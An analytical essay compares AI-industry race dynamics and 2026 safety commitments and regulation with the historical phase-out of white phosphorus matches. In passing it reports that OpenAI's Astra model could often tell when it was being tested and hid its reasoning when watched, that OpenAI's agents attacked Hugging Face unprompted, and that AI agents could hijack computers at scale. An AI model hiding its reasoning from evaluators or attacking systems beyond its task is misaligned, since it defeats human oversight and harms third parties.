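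In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, or 13 weeks, the delay would use up nearly half of it:

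6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46 per cent.

Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that even if all companies agree that a slower pace would be safer, none wants to slow down first, because that would give its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. Players in a game have far less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that a developer's position in the race can affect how careful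 it is. A match maker who fell behind one year could recover the next by cutting his prices, but an AI developer may fear that a rival will use its better model to build a still better one.

### Promises with conditions

Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, even if no other company did. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

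These conditions reflect the same fear as the Belgian match makers' offer of 1895. But the Belgians offered to become more careful once others did, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had promised precautions and then allowed themselves to drop some of them if competition required it. The Belgian offer could lead to a common rule, while these exemptions only protect the companies in the absence of one.

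That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made an offer closer to the match makers'. He proposed three steps for slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them without waiting for anyone else.

| Promise or proposal | What it depends on | Nearest case in the match trade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety requirements, 2025 | Competitors having similar requirements | The 1905 draft treaty, which would lapse if one state stayed out |
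| Anthropic's pause, February 2026 | A significant lead over competitors | None |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company, September 2026 | Nothing | Diamond's surrender of its patent before Congress passed a law |
| Common standards and limits on the pace of development, September 2026 | Other companies in democratic countries, with government support | Diamond's earlier offer to share the patent if the law banned white phosphorus |
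| International coordination, September 2026 | China and other authoritarian states, and a way to check on them | Belgium's refusal to join the convention without Japan |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The blogger thezvi later complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had given evaluators the same access as an employee, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

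Anthropic also acted on its own in November. It barred itself from using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models until 14 days after training, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to do the same.

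### Free techniques and opposition to a rule

Amodei hopes that good techniques will spread even without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Few match workers could choose an employer by the paste it used, so they had no such influence. AI researchers can choose, but the evidence that their choices change other companies' behaviour is Amodei's own account.

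Publishing a technique should also make a rule requiring it easier to accept. If Congress required every developer to use a filter like Anthropic's and Anthropic charged for it, other developers would have the same complaint that small American match makers had against Diamond. Publication removes that complaint, but most opponents of AI rules in 2026 had other objections.

Some critics distrusted Anthropic, the company making the proposal. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and shut others out. Their suspicion resembles the independent match makers' fear of Diamond, but free access to a filter would not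 remove that suspicion, because these critics are worried about who controls the rules.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw AI more capable than humans. The bill resembles Denmark's 1874 ban, which did not wait for a good substitute. A cheap filter would not satisfy either side, since Trump does not want developers to slow down and Casar does not think slowing down is enough.

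### No technique yet does what sesquisulphide did

A factory that changed to sesquisulphide removed the poison from its match paste, and new cases of phossy jaw stopped. No AI safety technique has had a comparable effect. Filters block many dangerous requests, and the training methods that Anthropic's agents found reduced ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, but neither rules out other faults. In 1908 Parliament also knew which substance to ban, whereas legislators cannot yet name an ingredient whose removal would make an AI model safe.

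Testing a finished AI model is much less reliable than testing a match for white phosphorus, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

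Inspecting how a company trains its models should help, so Amodei wants evaluators inside the company. He compares them to the officials who sometimes work inside banks. But evaluators need far more access than a match inspector taking a sample of paste, and an AI company has more reason to resist them than a match manufacturer had to resist an inspector.

AI could also harm many more people than white phosphorus, which mainly hurt the workers who handled it, though matches also poisoned some children. Amodei warns that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He bases this on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. His forecast may be wrong, and he admits that the incident hurt nobody, so it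 is harder to campaign on than the injuries of match workers who lost their jaws.

Rivals have a reason to help one another when a danger threatens them all. A Belgian match maker's workers were no safer if a factory in Osaka stopped using white phosphorus, and he cared about Japan only as a competitor. An American AI developer could suffer directly from a Chinese developer's mistake, and vice versa, so either would benefit from giving the other a safety technique even if it got nothing in return.

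AI safeguards also change faster. Match makers could use sesquisulphide for decades without new research, but Anthropic replaced its filter within a year, and attackers will look for ways around the new one. A law that required today's best technique could soon be out of date, so an AI rule probably has to specify the required result and let an agency revise the details.

### How sharing a safety technique can raise the risk

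Even an effective safety technique can increase the danger if it makes people willing to use a more powerful system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this with a mathematical model of two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each round. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from level 2, use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both. At level 3 the technology is completely safe.

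The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and a disaster gives each state −1. Here *e* measures the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. A technique that makes the powerful version safer reduces the risk each time a state uses that version, but a state that had been waiting may then decide to use it too. This second effect is called risk compensation.

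In one example, enmity is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 while the other starts at level 1. Each has a 25 per cent chance of moving up after a round. A level 2 state that uses the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Attempts achieve nothing half the time with level 1 technology and 5 per cent of the time with level 2 technology.

If using the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use their most powerful version at once. Suppose a shared technique cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent. At 21 per cent, the state that is behind draws level in about 43 per cent of races, and about 8.7 per cent of those end in disaster:

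43% × 8.7% ≈ 4%.

At 16 per cent, neither state waits, and the race has about a 17 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Although the technique has made each use about a quarter less dangerous, it has made the race as a whole more than four times as dangerous.

Once both states are using the powerful version anyway, further safety improvements reduce the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using it already, so sharing safety results is more likely to help them than competitors who have been holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially.

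Their model of states competing for a decisive advantage fits the match trade poorly because no match maker was holding back a more dangerous match until someone made it safer. It fits some AI companies better. In November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. A better detector would therefore lead directly to the release of a more powerful model. Whether that increased the total risk would depend on how well the detector worked. A better detector would do less to speed up releases at a developer that already releases its models as soon as it can.

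A commenter in the online discussion *notes on risk compensation* thought that AI companies and outside safety researchers mainly disagree about how large the danger is, and doubted that they want very different balances between safety and capability. If so, a company that underestimates the danger might release its model too early with or without the new technique, and better evidence about the danger could do more good than withholding the technique.

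Some safety methods also make the product better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt a method like this, so it can spread without a law. But sharing the method also gives a rival a more capable model, whereas sharing sesquisulphide only let a rival make much the same match at a slightly higher cost.

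### Safety sharing between rivals

In the early 1960s the United States helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer by sharing basic designs for permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from going off unless someone enters a code. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The locks also had a safety tax, since needing a code could delay a launch.

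The United States helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety technology, but it later withheld more complex safety technology from China and Pakistan while sharing such technology with Russia. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) compares these cases and argues that the complexity of the technology matters. Engineers can explain a simple device quickly, but a complex one requires practical know-how that they can pass on only by working together. They need enough trust to do this without giving away secrets.

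By this standard, sesquisulphide was easy to share because a factory needed little more than the recipe. An AI filter is harder to share because each developer has to adapt the filter to its own model, and rivals who help may learn something about that model. The Frontier Model Forum gives American companies regular contact of the kind Ding describes, but it has no Chinese members.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the nuclear locks. The United States may want to make Chinese AI safer to protect itself, but technical help could also make that AI more capable. RAND therefore considers incident reporting and procedures for managing risk safer areas to work on.

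Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing four areas of work. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn secrets, or a state may hide a way to cheat | Better |
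| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may promote standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | A rival could use them to build more capable AI | Worse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps people make weapons | The tests may reveal national security information | Worse |

Verification and protocols are more like the chemist's test for white phosphorus and the Berne convention's exchange of reports than like the safe match paste, because they do not make a model safer by themselves. This suggests that AI rivals may find it easier to agree on how to check a promise than to share the techniques they need to keep it.

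The leader in a race could also ask for something in return for sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Diamond's first offer was similar, but Congress could enforce the other match makers' side of the bargain, while two states would have to rely on each continuing to benefit from it.

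China and the United States have done little to prepare for such a bargain. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect American dominance. Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. RAND recommended this kind of modest cooperation.

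### What could take the place of the tax and the import ban

The American match law combined a prohibitive tax with an import ban. No AI law does both, though the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the import ban.

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A foreign developer therefore cannot lawfully gain an advantage in Europe by ignoring the rules.

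But the Commission has a harder job than a customs officer checking for a certificate that matches contained no white phosphorus. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission has to judge whether they have done enough. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. If the model were popular, European customers might blame the law, as Swiss buyers did when they lost their strike-anywhere match.

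California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. As passed, it does not require an outside audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue of several billion dollars. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its own separate policy, so the published plan may not be the one that guides the company's decisions.

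State AI laws may also lose their force. The White House has proposed that federal rules override them, but a July copy of the proposal's entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not yet enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. One national rule would put developers in different states on equal terms, as the match tax did for match manufacturers, but a weak one could remove stricter state rules without replacing them.

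Liability, the duty to pay for harm, raises the cost of unsafe AI without requiring legislators to choose a technique. The cost of sick match workers gave the French state a similar reason to give up white phosphorus. Amodei thinks AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law, but he does not think liability is enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so if one worth $100 billion caused a disaster that did $500 billion in damage, at least $400 billion of the loss would fall on others. Liability also comes too late to protect the people the disaster harms.

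The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives of six companies on 29 September 2026, is broader but weaker. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. They could use the accord to prepare for a law, much as the British match makers' association made it easier to negotiate a ban. Without a law, a company that spends more on safety still has to compete with companies that break their promises or never signed.

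Amodei's proposed legislation would be closer to the 1912 tax. According to Common Dreams, it would require independent tests, let the government block unsafe models and impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Every American developer would face the same delay, so Anthropic would no longer fall behind its American competitors by waiting. As of 30 November 2026, the proposal was only an outline.

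It would still leave American developers competing with Chinese ones abroad. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which slows Chinese developers but does not require them to take the same precautions. Belgium, by contrast, waited to accept the white phosphorus ban until Japan had accepted it.
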